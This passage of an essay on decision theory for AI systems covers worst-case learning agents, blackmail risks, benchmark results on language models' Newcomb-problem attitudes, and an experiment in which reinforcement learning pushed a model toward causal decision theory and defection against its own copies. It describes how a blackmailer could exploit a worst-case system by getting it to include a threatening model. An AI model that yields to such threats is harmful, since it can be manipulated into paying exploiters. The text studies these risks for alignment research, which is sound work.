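This design also gives up any benefits the contested dispositions might bring. If EDT is correct and most distant correlated agents are allies, a system that never helps them may forgo more than it gains from all the Newcomb problems it faces. A developer who accepts the evidentialist's wager may therefore want to include a disposition to help these agents as well. She can at least take her time and use evidence to estimate how many there are, whereas the system would have to make that estimate while talking to someone who is trying to get money from it.

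The developer must also decide which theories are plausible enough to include. The more she includes, the fewer dispositions they all endorse, and including one as odd as the Contrary Theory could rule out cooperation between copies. She needs at least rough credences to exclude it, so she still depends on them, but less. This approach still seems the best of the three because it avoids the blackmail losses and requires her to settle much less.

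### Worst-case learning agents

A developer who doubts that she can assign sensible probabilities at all could build a system that prepares for the worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests small agents of this kind. Infra-Bayesianism separates ordinary uncertainty, to which an agent can assign probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, where it has no basis for assigning them. The agent keeps a set of possible models of the world, calculates each policy's expected reward under every model, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

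In their Newcomb problem, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor of accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α, so the expected reward is

10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

This increases with p when 10(2α − 1) is more than 1, or α is above 0.55. The agent consistently chose the best policy, taking one box above this accuracy and both boxes below it.

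The result is little evidence about preparing for the worst, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The agent had only one model to consider, so the worst case and the expected case were the same. It took one box because in its model the prediction depended on its policy, and an ordinary maximiser of expected reward with that model would also take one box.

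Aryal and colleagues' trap experiment is a better test. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One pays 1 point 70% of the time, and the other pays 1 point 30% of the time. In a risky world, the better lever sometimes loses the agent 1,000 points. They compared the worst-case agent with a Bayesian agent, which begins with a definite probability that the world is risky and maximises expected reward. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world.

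| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Preparing for the worst protected the agent when its starting probability was badly wrong, but in mostly safe worlds the agent's median regret was about a hundred times higher. Aryal and colleagues tested only simple problems with a few possible outcomes and left decisions with several steps to future work.

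Such a system would refuse the stranger with ten billion systems, because in the worst case he is lying and it loses $1,000. It is more vulnerable to threats. If its set of models includes one in which the blackmailer will do $1,000,000 of damage to anyone who refuses, it should pay any smaller sum, however improbable that model is. A blackmailer therefore only needs to get the system to include such a model in its set. This is a serious drawback for a developer worried about exploitation.

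### What current models answer

Developers of language models do not usually program a decision theory into them, so any disposition they have comes from training. The main test is a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench, which Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test capability, such as whether a model can work out what a theory recommends. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Random guessing would score 40% on the capability questions.

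The test's capability questions are now almost too easy. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. The paper's index of reasoning ability excludes the attitude questions.

The 2024 study found that more capable models were more likely to take one box, and later tests also found a preference for one-boxing. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis, put 64 problems to 15 models and collected 5,760 responses. On average, 84% of them supported EDT. But the models scored 93.8% on questions about EDT and only 48.7% on questions about CDT, so some of this apparent preference may come from not understanding CDT.

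Anthropic also tests for such attitudes. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a decision theory evaluation in its alignment assessment. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on an earlier model's system card, describes an almost perfect trend in which models with a better understanding of decision theory agree with EDT more often. But Claude Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT when asked directly.

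The trend may equally be towards FDT, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly all the attitude questions. Members of the DTBench team examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, after excluding those that also tested something else. They thought EDT and FDT agreed on 13 of the 17. Only two involved the difference between EDT and theories that evaluate policies from the agent's position before an observation. The team is considering adding more questions of that kind, from which a developer would learn more about whether a model keeps promises or gives in to threats.

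*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box. The author then asked whether they would still do so if the prize in the opaque box were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. Four still took one box, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both, and one model declined to answer.

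These answers don't show that the four are principled one-boxers or that the other two were hedging. With the smaller prize, EDT also recommends taking both boxes unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time, and the prompt didn't give his accuracy. If he is 99% reliable, one-boxing has an evidential expected value of about $991 and taking both boxes about $1,010. DeepSeek and another model, Grok, both did this calculation, yet Grok still took one box. The author also warns that the wording may have influenced the answers and that a proper test would repeat each question thousands of times.

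### How training can change the disposition

The same post quotes a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who worry that developers might train systems towards CDT without noticing. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) shows one way this could happen. The experimenters trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, in which each side can give up 1 point so that the other gets 2. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that score well.

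For each prompt, the model produced 16 responses. The experimenters scored each by how its choice would do on average against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Suppose eight responses cooperate and eight defect. A cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and a defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors:

cooperator: (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15 = −0.07

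defector: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 1.07

Training therefore favours defection whatever the mix of cooperators and defectors, even though 16 cooperators would score 1 each and 16 defectors would score 0. This method compares responses the way CDT compares acts, by changing one choice while holding the others fixed. Under all three theories, the developer should build in cooperation between copies, but this method trains it away.

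The training also changed Kimi's answers outside the game. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi said yes in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory in all 100 attempts.

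The experimenters designed the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that developers would train commercial models on games exactly like this one. The pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in more general training with several agents, and further training might easily reverse it. They propose having one team try to induce the effect under more realistic conditions while another looks for ways to prevent it.
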